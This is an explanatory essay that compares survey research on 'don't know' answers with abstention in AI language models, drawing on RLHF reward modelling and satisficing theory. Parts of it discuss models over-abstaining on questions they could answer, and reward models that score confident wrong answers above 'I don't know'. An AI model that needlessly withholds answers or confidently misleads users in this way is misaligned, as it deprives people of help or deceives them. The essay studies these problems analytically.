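# Teaching AI models to say "I don't know": what survey research on "don't know" answers implies

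## What a "don't know" answer is, in surveys and in AI training

A don't-know response (DK) is a survey answer in which the respondent says they don't know or have no opinion. Some respondents pick it from a list of options, and others volunteer it when the list has no such option. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also sometimes write "I don't know" instead of answering, which AI researchers call abstention. Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about what a DK means. The question now matters to AI developers too, because they train models partly on the judgements of people who compare replies, and some of those replies are abstentions.

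The grading instructions of *SealQA* (2025), a test for models that search the web, include the worked example "What are the names of Barack Obama's children?" The answer is Malia and Sasha. Whether a person or a model is asked, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Survey respondent | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Says "Malia and Sasha" | Writes "Malia and Sasha" |
| Wrong answer | Says "Jenna and Barbara", who are George W. Bush's daughters | Writes the same wrong names |
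| Justified abstention | Says "don't know", and could not have named them | Writes "I don't know" where its best guess would probably have been wrong |
| Needless abstention | Says "don't know", though a moment's thought would have brought the names back | Writes "I don't know" where its best guess would probably have been right |

A grader can check an answer against an encyclopedia, but cannot tell a justified abstention from a needless one from the reply alone, because the difference depends on what the answer would have been. Common grading schemes do not try to separate the two. *Cortex* (2026), for instance, uses the grades correct, incorrect and not attempted, and "not attempted" covers every reply that admits ignorance, refuses, or is too vague to make a factual claim.

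With a model, however, researchers can sometimes recover the missing answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, describe systems in which the model always writes an answer and a separate program withholds it when estimated confidence is low. Researchers can still grade the withheld answer. They also checked how models trained to abstain had answered the same questions before that training. On average across nine pairings of model and test, the earlier version had answered about 84% of the declined questions wrong. The other 16% or so may have been declined needlessly, although some of the earlier correct answers may have been lucky guesses. A survey interviewer can learn something comparable only by pressing the respondent for a guess.

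### Abstaining too much and too little

A model gives the equivalent of a survey DK when it declines to answer because it does not know or is not sure enough. *Know Your Limits*, a research review by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer. A model might abstain for reasons such as a question that nobody could answer, low confidence in its reply, or a conflict with human values such as safety. Safety refusals raise different issues from a DK, because a model that declines to explain how to build a weapon may know how. A hedge such as "I think" or "perhaps" also differs from a DK, because it weakens a claim but still gives the reader an answer.

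Under-abstention means answering when the chance of being right is too low to justify an answer. Over-abstention means declining questions the model could have answered well enough. Both definitions depend on the model's chance of being right, and a single reply can be a misleading sign of that chance. A model with a one-in-ten chance of naming the children correctly may happen to get them right, but it has still under-abstained if that chance was too low. The minimum chance that justifies an answer depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

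The usual measure of over-abstention is cruder than the definition. In one version that Wen and colleagues list, people mark which questions a model ought to answer, and the researcher computes the share of those questions that the model declined. If people mark 80 questions as answerable, and a model gets 60 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its over-abstention rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the fraction of answerable queries on which the model abstains. But "answerable" describes the question, not this particular model's ability to answer it, and the model might have got several of the 10 declined questions wrong. The measure counts "I don't know" as a fault even on those questions, where it was the right reply.

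### Where a don't-know response arises

Survey methodologists divide answering a question into four steps, which *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarises for AI researchers. The respondent has to understand the question and its options (comprehension), search memory for relevant information (retrieval), combine that information into an answer (integration), and fit the answer to the available options (mapping). Respondents can also return to an earlier step, for example when the options change how they understand the question. A failure to answer can arise at any of these steps, according to *How to Reduce Item Nonresponse in Face-to-Face Surveys?* (Grönemann, 2024).

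A respondent asked "How often did you see a doctor last year?" may say "don't know" at the comprehension stage because they cannot tell whether dentists count. Another understands the question but cannot remember, which is a retrieval failure. Grönemann regards this kind of "don't know" as a valid response that does not harm the data. At integration, someone recalls a visit in spring and a few more around an operation, but gives up before adding them together. At mapping, someone has arrived at "five" but can choose only from "rarely", "sometimes" and "often". Respondents also edit their answers at this stage. Someone who would rather not discuss their health may say "don't know" because it is more polite than refusing outright, and Grönemann thinks it plausible that people do this.

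Interviewers record "don't know" the same way whatever the reason for it, so a single "don't know" is hard to interpret. Many of them together are more informative. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. When more people said "don't know" to a question, those who did answer it tended to be less confident. The percentage saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered.

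The four steps help locate errors but explain little about why a respondent would make the effort to take them. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, a review of this approach, finds that it is still productive but needs to be supplemented with accounts of motivation and the social side of an interview.

### Facts and attitudes

Much of the dispute over "don't know" answers concerns attitude questions, such as whether the government should spend more on defence. Unlike a factual question, an attitude question has no answer that someone other than the respondent could check, and the respondent may not have one stored either. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued that most people answer political questions from whatever ideas come to mind at that moment. As evidence, they noted that reported attitudes change a great deal when interviewers put the same question to the same people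 several times.

The table of four outcomes does not apply to attitude questions, because nobody can give a wrong answer about their own view of defence spending. But someone with no opinion can still give a substantive answer (one that takes a position), which is called a non-attitude. The main worry about discouraging DKs on attitude questions is therefore that people will invent opinions, whereas on factual questions it is that they will make wrong guesses, which researchers can count.

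Survey researchers have no settled practice on whether to offer "don't know" as an answer to attitude questions. Pew Research Center's *How adding a 'Don't know' response option can affect cross-national survey results* (2023) reports that the organisation's international surveys have typically not offered an explicit "don't know" option. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien say earlier researchers held that the option shrinks the usable sample without improving the answers, but they argue that it can have important effects.

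### How raters' choices train a model

A language model writes "I don't know" when its training has made that answer likely, a process the four steps do not describe. One part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. Before a model learns to do so, it only continues text. In Lambert's example, one such model completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the correct answer, George W. Bush, and then continues with text about governors, treaties and the calendar.

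In RLHF the instruction-following model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater, a person who compares or scores replies, chooses the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model with its output layer changed, which takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores of two replies, A and B, into a predicted choice:

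P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose reply A is the confident error "Jenna and Barbara", with a score of 1.5, and reply B is "I don't know", with a score of 0.5. The difference r_B − r_A is −1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks the wrong names is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), about 0.73. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability.

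Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the wrong names and 1.31 if the rater picked "I don't know", so a less probable choice moves the scores more. If 73 raters in 100 picked the wrong names, the gap between the two scores would settle close to 1. The formula has no term for truth, which can affect the scores only when raters recognise an error and mark it down.

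Developers then use the reward model to train the answering model. The answering model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the answering model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty limits how far the answering model drifts from its starting point. This training will make abstentions on similar questions rarer if confident wrong names score above "I don't know", and more common if they score below it.

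According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available data behind the scores typically contain only the prompts, the replies, a label for the preferred reply and often a timestamp. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a rater knew the names of Obama's children, looked them up or chose the reply that sounded better. Developers treat disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference.

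RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify. Those methods may affect when a current model abstains as much as raters do.

### Three roles for "don't know"

In AI training, a "don't know" can be the model's answer to a user's question, or a rater's answer when the developer asks which of two replies is better. The model's "I don't know" can also be one of the replies the rater is comparing. An argument about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a survey finding that people say "don't know" when they are tired might apply to raters late in a shift, but it would not show that models abstain because they are tired or that raters dislike reading abstentions.

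Survey research applies most directly to raters, since they are people answering a closed question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that RLHF assumes raters have a preference between the replies and that the task captures it. They doubt both assumptions for unfamiliar or value-laden judgements, where raters, like many survey respondents, may have no opinion. They accept that when one reply is clearly better, the choice probably reflects a stable preference.

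A rater comparing "Jenna and Barbara" with "I don't know" as answers to a question about Obama's children faces both a question of fact, whether the names are right, and one closer to an attitude, whether a wrong name is worse than no name. The rater may have a firm view on the second while having no idea who Obama's children are. Eckman and colleagues also observe that surveys mostly ask people about themselves and contain many different questions, while labelling tasks more often have people judge something external, over long runs of similar items.

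The comparison is weakest when the model is treated as the respondent. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each with an original and an altered version. Some alterations are known to shift people's answers, such as adding a "don't know" option to a scale that already had a middle position. Others were typos and scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. No model reproduced the human pattern on all five biases tested, and every model shifted its answers in response to the typos or scrambling.

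Those models are now old, but the problem remains. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several later studies in which simulated respondents vary less than real people and answer too consistently. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that output can look like survey data without being valid evidence. In this research, models stand in for people, largely on matters of opinion, so the findings may not apply to a model's own abstentions on factual questions. They still give good reason not to assume that what causes DKs in people also causes them in models.

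Surveys provide little direct evidence on how people rate a "don't know" answer, because a questionnaire does not normally have one respondent grade another's answer. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from survey findings on how people make judgments when they lack the relevant knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how to treat a "don't know", whether it comes from a person or an AI model. Some consider it an honest report of having no answer, which those who collect answers should welcome. Proponents of satisficing theory, which concerns answers that look acceptable but skip the mental work a good answer needs, hold that a "don't know" is often a way to avoid effort. Others maintain that it hides answers people could give if pressed. One proposal from AI research is to determine when a model should abstain by using a scoring rule, with set values for right answers, wrong answers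 and abstentions, instead of raters' judgment.

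## The view that "don't know" is an honest report and should be welcomed

Some survey researchers take people who say "don't know" at their word and worry more about people who have no answer but give one anyway. Their case began with evidence that many people's answers were unstable. The University of Michigan asked the same American adults the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He inferred from roll-call votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept to their side.

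### Converse and the unstable answers

Ordinary changes of mind do not explain this pattern well. If people had been gradually changing their views, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them equally well. Converse therefore proposed that the public contained two groups, one with fixed opinions and one whose members answered at random. If 6 of every 20 people had fixed opinions and the other 14 answered by tossing a coin, about 7 of the 14 would give the same answer twice by chance, bringing the total to 13 in 20.

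Converse used the third interview to test the idea. If it was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not have helped predict their 1960 answer. Those who stayed on one side included both people with firm opinions and people who had given the same random answer twice by chance, so their answers should have been partly predictable. Converse chose a question on whether the government should leave "things like electric power and housing" to private business. He calculated that the correlation between the 1958 and 1960 answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, should be 0.00 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The other questions fitted less closely, which he attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. He estimated that fewer than 20%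 of the electorate had a real opinion on power and housing.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review of this research, lists the motives that Converse suggested for why people without an opinion answer anyway: they want to hide their ignorance, to give the interviewer the answers she came for, or to meet an obligation they feel to answer. Converse had little direct evidence for these motives beyond his own experience of interviewing, in which some people made it plain that they were answering out of courtesy. The interviewers had also told respondents that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion", but if Converse was right, that general permission was far from enough to get people to admit they had none.

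Converse's critics, among them the political scientists Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, blamed the questions for the unstable answers. Smith agrees that the question on power and housing was poor, since it asked about two things at once and left "handle" undefined. Someone who wanted private electricity companies under a strict regulator, and private housing with some public housing for the poor, could reasonably have agreed in one interview and disagreed in the next. But bad wording cannot explain a later comparison by Converse. In a panel from the 1970s, interviewers asked people to rate politicians on the same scale, changing only the name in each question. Ratings of Edward Kennedy two years apart correlated at 0.72, and ratings of the less famous senator Henry Jackson at 0.45.

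Smith also checked the original interviews to see whether the switchers' answers on power and housing were related to their other views. Among people who had stayed on one side, the average association with four other domestic questions was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958, compared with 0.09 and 0.13 among switchers. Purely random answers would have produced zero. Smith concludes that answers range from empty guesses to settled views, with no sharp line between having an opinion and not having one. This contradicts Converse's division of people into two groups, but his practical point largely holds, because the switchers' answers contained very little that a researcher could use.

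### Opinions about things that do not exist

Researchers can ask about something that does not exist to rule out the objection that an unstable answer had some opinion behind it. A critic can always raise that objection when the issue is real. George Bishop and colleagues asked about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and Smith reports that 33% of their sample from the Cincinnati area took a side on it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation, and between 26% and 31% offered an opinion. In an experiment that Bishop's team published in 1983, the share giving opinions fell from around 30% to 10% when the question included an explicit "don't know" option.

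In *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise without an interviewer. They asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their opinion of various organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight of the organisations were real, such as Greenpeace and the United Nations, and the researchers had made up the other six. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The others could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them so. The table shows the percentage in each half who gave an opinion of the invented organisations.

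| Invented organisation | No "don't know" option | "Don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | 85% | 64% |
| Coastal Aid Agency | 78% | 41% |
| German Nuclear Forum | 66% | 24% |
| Prague Energy Transition Initiative | 65% | 22% |
| World Space Agency | 59% | 21% |
| Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation | 39% | 8% |

Offering a "don't know" option cut invented opinions by about 35 percentage points on average. It worked best in relative terms for the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name gives no hint of what it might do, and worst for the Environmental Court, on which nearly two-thirds of respondents still gave an opinion. The option therefore stops many people who have no opinion from inventing one, but not those who believe they have understood the question.

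The differences between the names also suggest that the answers weren't purely random. Schuman and Presser had noticed the same thing with the Monetary Control Act, one of the obscure laws they asked about. Many respondents seem to have assumed from the name that the law was meant to curb inflation, and supported it because they wanted inflation curbed. The law actually dealt with bank regulation. Smith distinguishes this kind of inference from two other ways people arrive at an opinion on something invented, which are confusing it with something real and picking an answer blindly to avoid admitting ignorance.

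Andersen and colleagues timed every answer and found that people were more likely to give an invented opinion when they answered quickly. They conclude that most respondents reacted to a cue in the name with little deliberation. This complicates the charge that "don't know" is the lazy answer, because on a screen with two buttons marked "positive" and "negative", pressing one is the easiest way to get to the next page.

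A defender of this view still has to show that the problem extends to real issues. Gallup found in the 1970s that 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important a balanced budget was, but 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced and 8% wrongly thought it was. Such gaps between opinion and knowledge are suggestive, but Smith warns against reading too much into them. A person who objects to minimum wages on principle can oppose an increase without knowing the current rate.

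### What happens when surveys offer the option

Stronger evidence on real issues comes from split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different versions of a question. Offering a "don't know" option raises the number of people who choose it, and *No Opinion Filters* (Hippler et al., 1988) counts this among the most dependable results in research on question wording. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the rise was typically 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of respondents declined to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the interviewer did not mention "don't know", and 22.4% declined when the interviewer did. Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who say "don't know" if the question offers it and take a side if it does not.

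Elkjær and Wlezien designed their experiment to settle the dispute about what floaters have in mind when they take a side. In the autumn of 2022 they put eight political questions to 4,810 American adults from an online panel, matched to the population on age, gender and ethnicity. The questions covered abortion, border security, capital gains tax, the estate tax, an infrastructure bill, the minimum wage, transgender people in the military and vaccine mandates. Everyone could answer "support" or "oppose", or skip the question. A random half could also choose "don't know". After giving each opinion, respondents said how sure they were of it, and at the end they answered five factual questions about politics.

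Without a "don't know" option, people skipped a question 10 times in 19,240. With the option, they chose "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times in 19,240, or 15%. Letting people skip therefore did almost nothing to separate those with opinions from those without. The share saying "don't know" was 38.5% on the estate tax, 20% on capital gains tax, and between about 6% and 13% on the other six issues. People who got at most one of the factual questions right chose "don't know" about twice as often as those who got four or five right.

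The researchers also asked everyone three of the questions again, offering the "don't know" option only to those who had not had it before. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and then found the option gone, wrote to complain: "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer". The respondent asked the researchers to treat the second answer as forced and invalid.

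People who wanted to save effort would also choose "don't know" more often when a survey offered it, so these counts alone do not show that floaters lack opinions. Elkjær and Wlezien therefore looked at confidence. If the option removes people who have no real view, those who still answer should be more confident. They were, by 0.2 standard deviations on average. The difference was small on the minimum wage (0.07) and large on the estate tax (0.6), where average confidence rose from 3.0 to about 3.4 on a four-point scale. Elkjær and Wlezien think satisficing theory gives no reason to expect this, but it may. Someone avoiding effort is also most likely to opt out where working out a view would be hard, and they might well have little confidence in a view worked out in such a case.

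### Confidence and the share who say "don't know"

Other evidence links "don't know" to low confidence across whole surveys. Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* found that the link is much stronger among similar questions. Across all the questions, the percentage of people saying "don't know" explained about half of the variation in other people's confidence. In one set of similar questions, on two recent presidents and ten contenders for the 2020 Democratic nomination, it explained more than 90%.

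Graham explains this with a threshold model, in which a person says "don't know" when their confidence falls below some minimum. On an unfamiliar topic, nearly everyone's confidence is lower, so more people fall below the minimum and those above it tend to be closer to it. If that is how people decide, a "don't know" is a rough but truthful report of low confidence. "Don't know" answers also help researchers judge everyone else's answers, and researchers lose this information when an online survey leaves the option out and almost nobody skips the question.

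Older studies also support this view. *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002), a review by a leading critic of the "don't know" option, describes several of them. In research from 1952, the more people said "don't know" to a question, the less consistently the other respondents answered it over time (a correlation of −0.91). When two American polling organisations asked the same questions at about the same time, their "don't know" rates differed in level but had a correlation of 0.67 across the questions, so the rates were not arbitrary. People also say "don't know" more often when they know little about a topic, have little interest in it or have seen little news about it. Krosnick points out that such people may also be the least willing to make an effort, so this last pattern could reflect either honest reporting or low effort.

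An honest "don't know" can come from someone who is torn as well as from someone who has no opinion. The Michigan interviews of 1956 recorded "no opinion" separately from "not sure, it depends", and Smith calculates that about 60% of those who took no side had no opinion, while 34% were undecided. On the 1958 question about power and housing, 23% of the undecided had been to college, compared with 4% of those with no opinion.

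### Does the option change the results?

If people without opinions answer at random when they have to choose, leaving out the "don't know" option should pull the result of any two-sided question towards 50–50. Elkjær and Wlezien found little sign of this in the sample as a whole. Among those who gave an opinion, the balance moved towards 50–50 on six of the eight issues, but only the 3-percentage-point shift on vaccine mandates was statistically significant. Pooled over all eight issues, the shift was 1 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

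The results did change, however, among the least informed 18%. Without a "don't know" option, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the tax, a difference of 10 points. The option also moved their support for the infrastructure bill 5.6 points further from an even split, and their support for *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had established a right to abortion, 7.2 points further. The best informed respondents' answers hardly changed on any of the three issues. On the infrastructure bill and abortion, the option reversed which of the two groups appeared more supportive.

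Three significant shifts in eight tests are more than chance would normally produce. Still, the least informed did not move in the predicted direction on capital gains tax, which drew the second-highest share of "don't know" answers, or on border security or vaccine mandates. Elkjær and Wlezien suggest that, as Zaller and Feldman's account would predict, people may have answered those questions from a consideration that came easily to mind rather than at random.

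They also estimate that, of the floaters (people who would have said "don't know" but had no such option), about 37% on average answered at random and the rest had a preference. The share answering at random was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. The calculation assumes that floaters who have a preference divide in the same way as the people who gave an opinion when "don't know" was available. It would also count someone who reacted to a word in the question as having a preference, if those reactions divided in the same way. Even so, the estimates support the view that "don't know" means having no opinion only for poorly informed people and unfamiliar issues, not for nearly everyone who gives that answer.

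### The objection from unchanged correlations

The main objection to offering a "don't know" option comes from Schuman and Presser's own experiments. If floaters, who say "don't know" only when the option is offered, otherwise answer at random, then offering it should strengthen the correlations between related attitudes by removing their answers. Krosnick reports that in more than 20 experiments the option significantly changed a correlation only three times, strengthening it twice and weakening it once. He also reports that in a study with two interviews two months apart, people's answers were no more consistent when the questions included the option. Krosnick concludes that surveys should leave it out, and an article he published with twelve colleagues the same year helped to make that standard practice.

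One reply is that the test can detect only random answers. A respondent with no opinion about the Monetary Control Act may support it because it sounds like a measure against inflation. That answer will correlate with their other economic views, and they would probably give it again two months later. Andersen and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith in which opinions on obscure topics correlated with confidence in the government. A strong correlation therefore doesn't prove that people have opinions about the topic they were asked about.

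Another reply is that the effect would be small. Suppose two attitudes have a correlation of 0.30 and 20% of the sample are floaters. If all the floaters answered one of the questions by tossing a fair coin, the correlation would fall to 0.24. If only 37% of them did so and the others answered like everyone else, it would fall to about 0.28. With 700 people in each half of an experiment, the correlations in the two halves often differ by 0.05 by chance alone, so a single experiment would usually miss either drop.

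If this view is right, including floaters should still tend to weaken correlations across experiments, and the evidence gives that modest support. Bishop and colleagues had mixed results but judged that floaters mostly weakened correlations. In the General Social Survey experiment, seven of eight associations with other liberal or conservative attitudes were lower with floaters included, by an average of only 0.025.

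Floaters are people who choose "don't know" only when it is offered. Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the idea that floaters otherwise answer at random and that removing them would noticeably reduce the noise in the data. The remaining reason for offering the option is that answers given without it may not be about the question at all. That reason is serious when a researcher wants to know what the public thinks of the estate tax, but much weaker when the researcher only wants to know how attitudes to tax and to spending are correlated.

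### What this view recommends for training a model

A language model has no interviewer to impress, so Converse's explanation does not apply to it directly. The more useful lesson is that respondents without an answer seldom say so unless the question presents "don't know" as an acceptable reply. A developer who holds this view would first tell the model in its instructions that it may abstain, and include abstentions among the example replies it learns from. Elkjær and Wlezien's 10 skips in 19,240 suggest that allowing abstention without saying so would not be enough, at least if models resemble people in this respect.

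The developer would then reward abstention on questions that the model cannot answer. In the earlier example, the reward model scored the wrong names for Barack Obama's children above "I don't know". The developer would want "I don't know" to score higher than the wrong names if the model would probably get them wrong, but lower than the right names if the model can name them correctly. The reward therefore has to depend on which questions the particular model can answer correctly, and researchers have tried to account for this by fine-tuning models to decline the questions they tend to get wrong.

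Questions about invented subjects would be useful here, because the developer knows that no model can have the answer. If asked when the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation opened its first office, a model should reply that it does not know of any such foundation. The German results suggest also including names like "Environmental Court", since people were most likely to answer as if these were real.

Most of the survey evidence concerns attitudes, while developers mainly want models to abstain on questions of fact, where a wrong guess can mislead a user. This strengthens the case for welcoming a justified "I don't know", but it also makes an unnecessary one more harmful, because the user loses a correct answer. Among Elkjær and Wlezien's best-informed respondents, almost everyone who would have said "don't know" had a preference to report. Similarly, a developer who rewarded "I don't know" on every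 question would risk teaching a well-informed model to withhold answers.

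## The view that "don't know" often avoids effort

Someone who says "don't know" may have what they need to form an opinion but not want to make the effort. Krosnick made this suspicion part of a general theory of how survey answers go wrong, which he and Duane Alwin introduced in 1987. They took the word "satisficing" from Herbert Simon, who had used it in the 1950s for settling on a good-enough option instead of searching for the best.

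### How satisficing theory works

In Krosnick's 1991 version of the theory, which Roberts, Gilbert and colleagues (2019) describe in *Satisficing in Surveys*, people can cut the four steps of answering short to different degrees. In weak satisficing, they go through every step, but hastily. For example, someone asked whether to keep the estate tax remembers a single complaint about it and chooses abolition. In strong satisficing, they skip at least one step, for instance by saying "don't know" on hearing "estate tax", without searching memory at all. Other strong shortcuts are choosing whichever option keeps things as they are and picking at random, which Krosnick calls "mental coin-flipping".

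How often people do this depends on the difficulty of the task and on their own ability and motivation. A question is difficult if its wording is obscure or if it calls for a lot of recall. Ability includes general skill at thinking, knowledge of the topic and having formed an opinion beforehand. People are more motivated when the topic matters to them, when they think the survey is worthwhile and when they may have to account for their answers, and less motivated as an interview drags on. Krosnick combined the three factors in a formula, in which the weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ set how much each one counts:

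p(satisficing) = (a₁ × task difficulty) / (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

Suppose all the weights are 1 and a question has a difficulty of 1. For a respondent with ability 4 and motivation 4, the formula gives 1/16, or about 0.06. If tiredness halves their motivation, the result doubles to about 0.12. For a respondent with ability 2, the same tiredness raises it from about 0.12 to 0.25. Tiredness therefore adds twice as much satisficing for the less able respondent, and this kind of interaction distinguishes the theory from a simple list of causes. The result can exceed 1, so the formula is better read as a claim about how the factors combine than as a way to calculate a probability.

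A "don't know" option suits people who want to save effort because it requires no memory search and the researcher has already marked it as acceptable. Without the option, people can still tell an interviewer they don't know, but they have to give an answer they weren't offered, and that slight awkwardness may be enough to make them think. It may also lead them to pick an answer at random, which is worse for the researcher than a missing answer. The case for leaving the option out therefore depends on what the people who would have chosen it do instead.

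### The experiments of 2002

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) examined this view in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments from three household surveys conducted around 1990, face to face or by telephone. A rise in "don't know" answers could reflect either laziness or honesty, so the researchers checked whether answers got worse without the option and which people chose it.

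In the first survey, interviewers questioned the same people twice. Random answers would make people less consistent between interviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, answers scored 0.70 on questions without a "don't know" option and 0.73 on questions with one. In a simulation where everyone who chose the option answered at random instead, consistency fell to 0.59. The actual drop without the option was 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.14 drop in the simulation.

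This result is strong evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who would say "don't know" answers at random when that option isn't offered. It is weaker evidence that they thought the question through, because shortcuts can also produce consistent answers. Someone who always picks the option that keeps things as they are will look perfectly consistent, even though that habit is a form of strong satisficing under the theory.

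The second survey asked 1,182 people how they would vote in a referendum on a plan concerning oil spills. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration helped fund the research as part of an assessment of environmental damage. When the survey offered an explicit option to abstain, 17.2% of people abstained, compared with 4.7% when it did not.

Respondents saw different prices for the plan, which gave the researchers another way to test the quality of the answers. People who have thought about the plan should be less likely to support it at a high price than at a low one, while price should make no difference to people answering at random. If leaving out the option had produced thoughtless votes, price should have affected support less in the group without it. Krosnick and colleagues did not find that it did.

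However, the test had little power because the extra abstainers made up only an eighth of the sample. If support were 60% at a low price and 40% at a high one, replacing those abstentions with coin tosses would shrink the 20-point gap only to about 17 points. When the researchers simulated random votes from the abstainers, the loss of sensitivity to price reached only p < 0.10, short of the usual 0.05 standard, so even this worst case would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The finding that votes were no less sensitive to price therefore doesn't rule out many thoughtless votes.

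The least educated respondents were the most drawn to the option to abstain. Krosnick and colleagues treat education as a measure of cognitive skill, so they interpret this as the people who find the task hardest avoiding effort. But people with less education also tend to know less about politics, and Elkjær and Wlezien estimated that most of their least informed respondents had no preference to report on the issues where they would have said "don't know". The honest-report view therefore predicts the same pattern.

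The option also had a larger effect when people voted secretly than when they told the interviewer their vote. Satisficing theory attributes this to accountability, because people who answer aloud may feel they should be able to defend their answer and so think harder about it. But a secret vote also removes one of Converse's motives for inventing an opinion, the wish to hide ignorance from the interviewer, so more people could admit that they had no view. The experiment shows that privacy increases abstention, but not whether the additional people who abstained were avoiding effort or had no opinion.

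In the third survey, non-answers rose from 6% to 29% when the questions included a "don't know" option. The increase was greater for questions late in the interview and among people who reported making little effort. The effect of question position is the stronger evidence that people say "don't know" to avoid effort, because people get tired during an interview but are unlikely to lose their opinions. However, fatigue explains the difference only if early and late questions are equally hard, or if the same questions appear early for some people and late for others.

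Reported effort is more ambiguous. A person who says they made little effort may have been lazy, or may have stopped because they could recall nothing relevant. Someone who has never heard of the estate tax will honestly answer "don't know" and report having thought very little about the question.

The experiments are good evidence that offering a "don't know" option removes some reasonably good answers, and that fatigue is one cause. They do not show what share of "don't know" answers come from avoiding effort. Three of the four patterns in who chose the option (education, secrecy and reported effort) would also appear if most of those people were telling the truth.

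### What later studies found

By 2015 the theory had become a standard way to explain poor survey answers. Roberts and colleagues searched for research that used it and found 141 articles comparing the quality of answers between groups. They recorded whether each warning sign was more common on harder tasks and among less able or less motivated people, as the theory predicts. The table gives the results for five of those signs.

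| Sign of satisficing | Articles that studied it | Found an effect the theory predicts | Found the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying "don't know" | 38 | 24 | 8 |
| Choosing an option because of its place in the list | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| Leaving a question unanswered | 34 | 18 | 12 |
| Giving every item the same rating | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Agreeing with whatever the question states | 24 | 8 | 6 |

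"Don't know" answers fit the theory better than most of the other signs. The count probably overstates the support for the theory somewhat, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. It also combines predictions that differ in how well they test the theory. Harder questions and less able respondents should both produce more "don't know" answers, whether people are saving effort or lack an answer. Motivation separates the two views better, though not perfectly, since people who take no interest in a topic also form fewer opinions about it.

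Researchers have most often studied the least informative factors. Of the 141 articles, 78 examined task difficulty and 64 examined ability. Few examined the factors that can change a person's effort without changing what they know: nine looked at interview length, eight at accountability and four at incentives. Three articles measured effort by asking people about it. To measure ability, 36 articles used the respondent's highest level of education and only five used a test of cognitive skills.

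Education can mislead even as a rough guide. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2025), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed an online experiment on conspiracy theories and political misinformation. After they corrected a small coding error, people with postgraduate degrees appeared most likely to agree with a statement regardless of its content, the opposite of what satisficing theory would suggest. They present the result as a warning about low-quality online data. It could arise, for example, if people who click "agree" without reading also select a degree they do not have.

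The interactions that Krosnick's formula predicts have less support than the separate effects. Sixty-four articles included more than one of the three factors and so could have tested for an interaction, and half reported one. Roberts and colleagues also criticise how researchers interpret failed predictions. When a study finds no sign of satisficing where the theory predicts it, researchers usually conclude that people were not satisficing in that survey, and rarely that the theory is wrong or incomplete. If they interpreted every result that way, no result could count against the theory.

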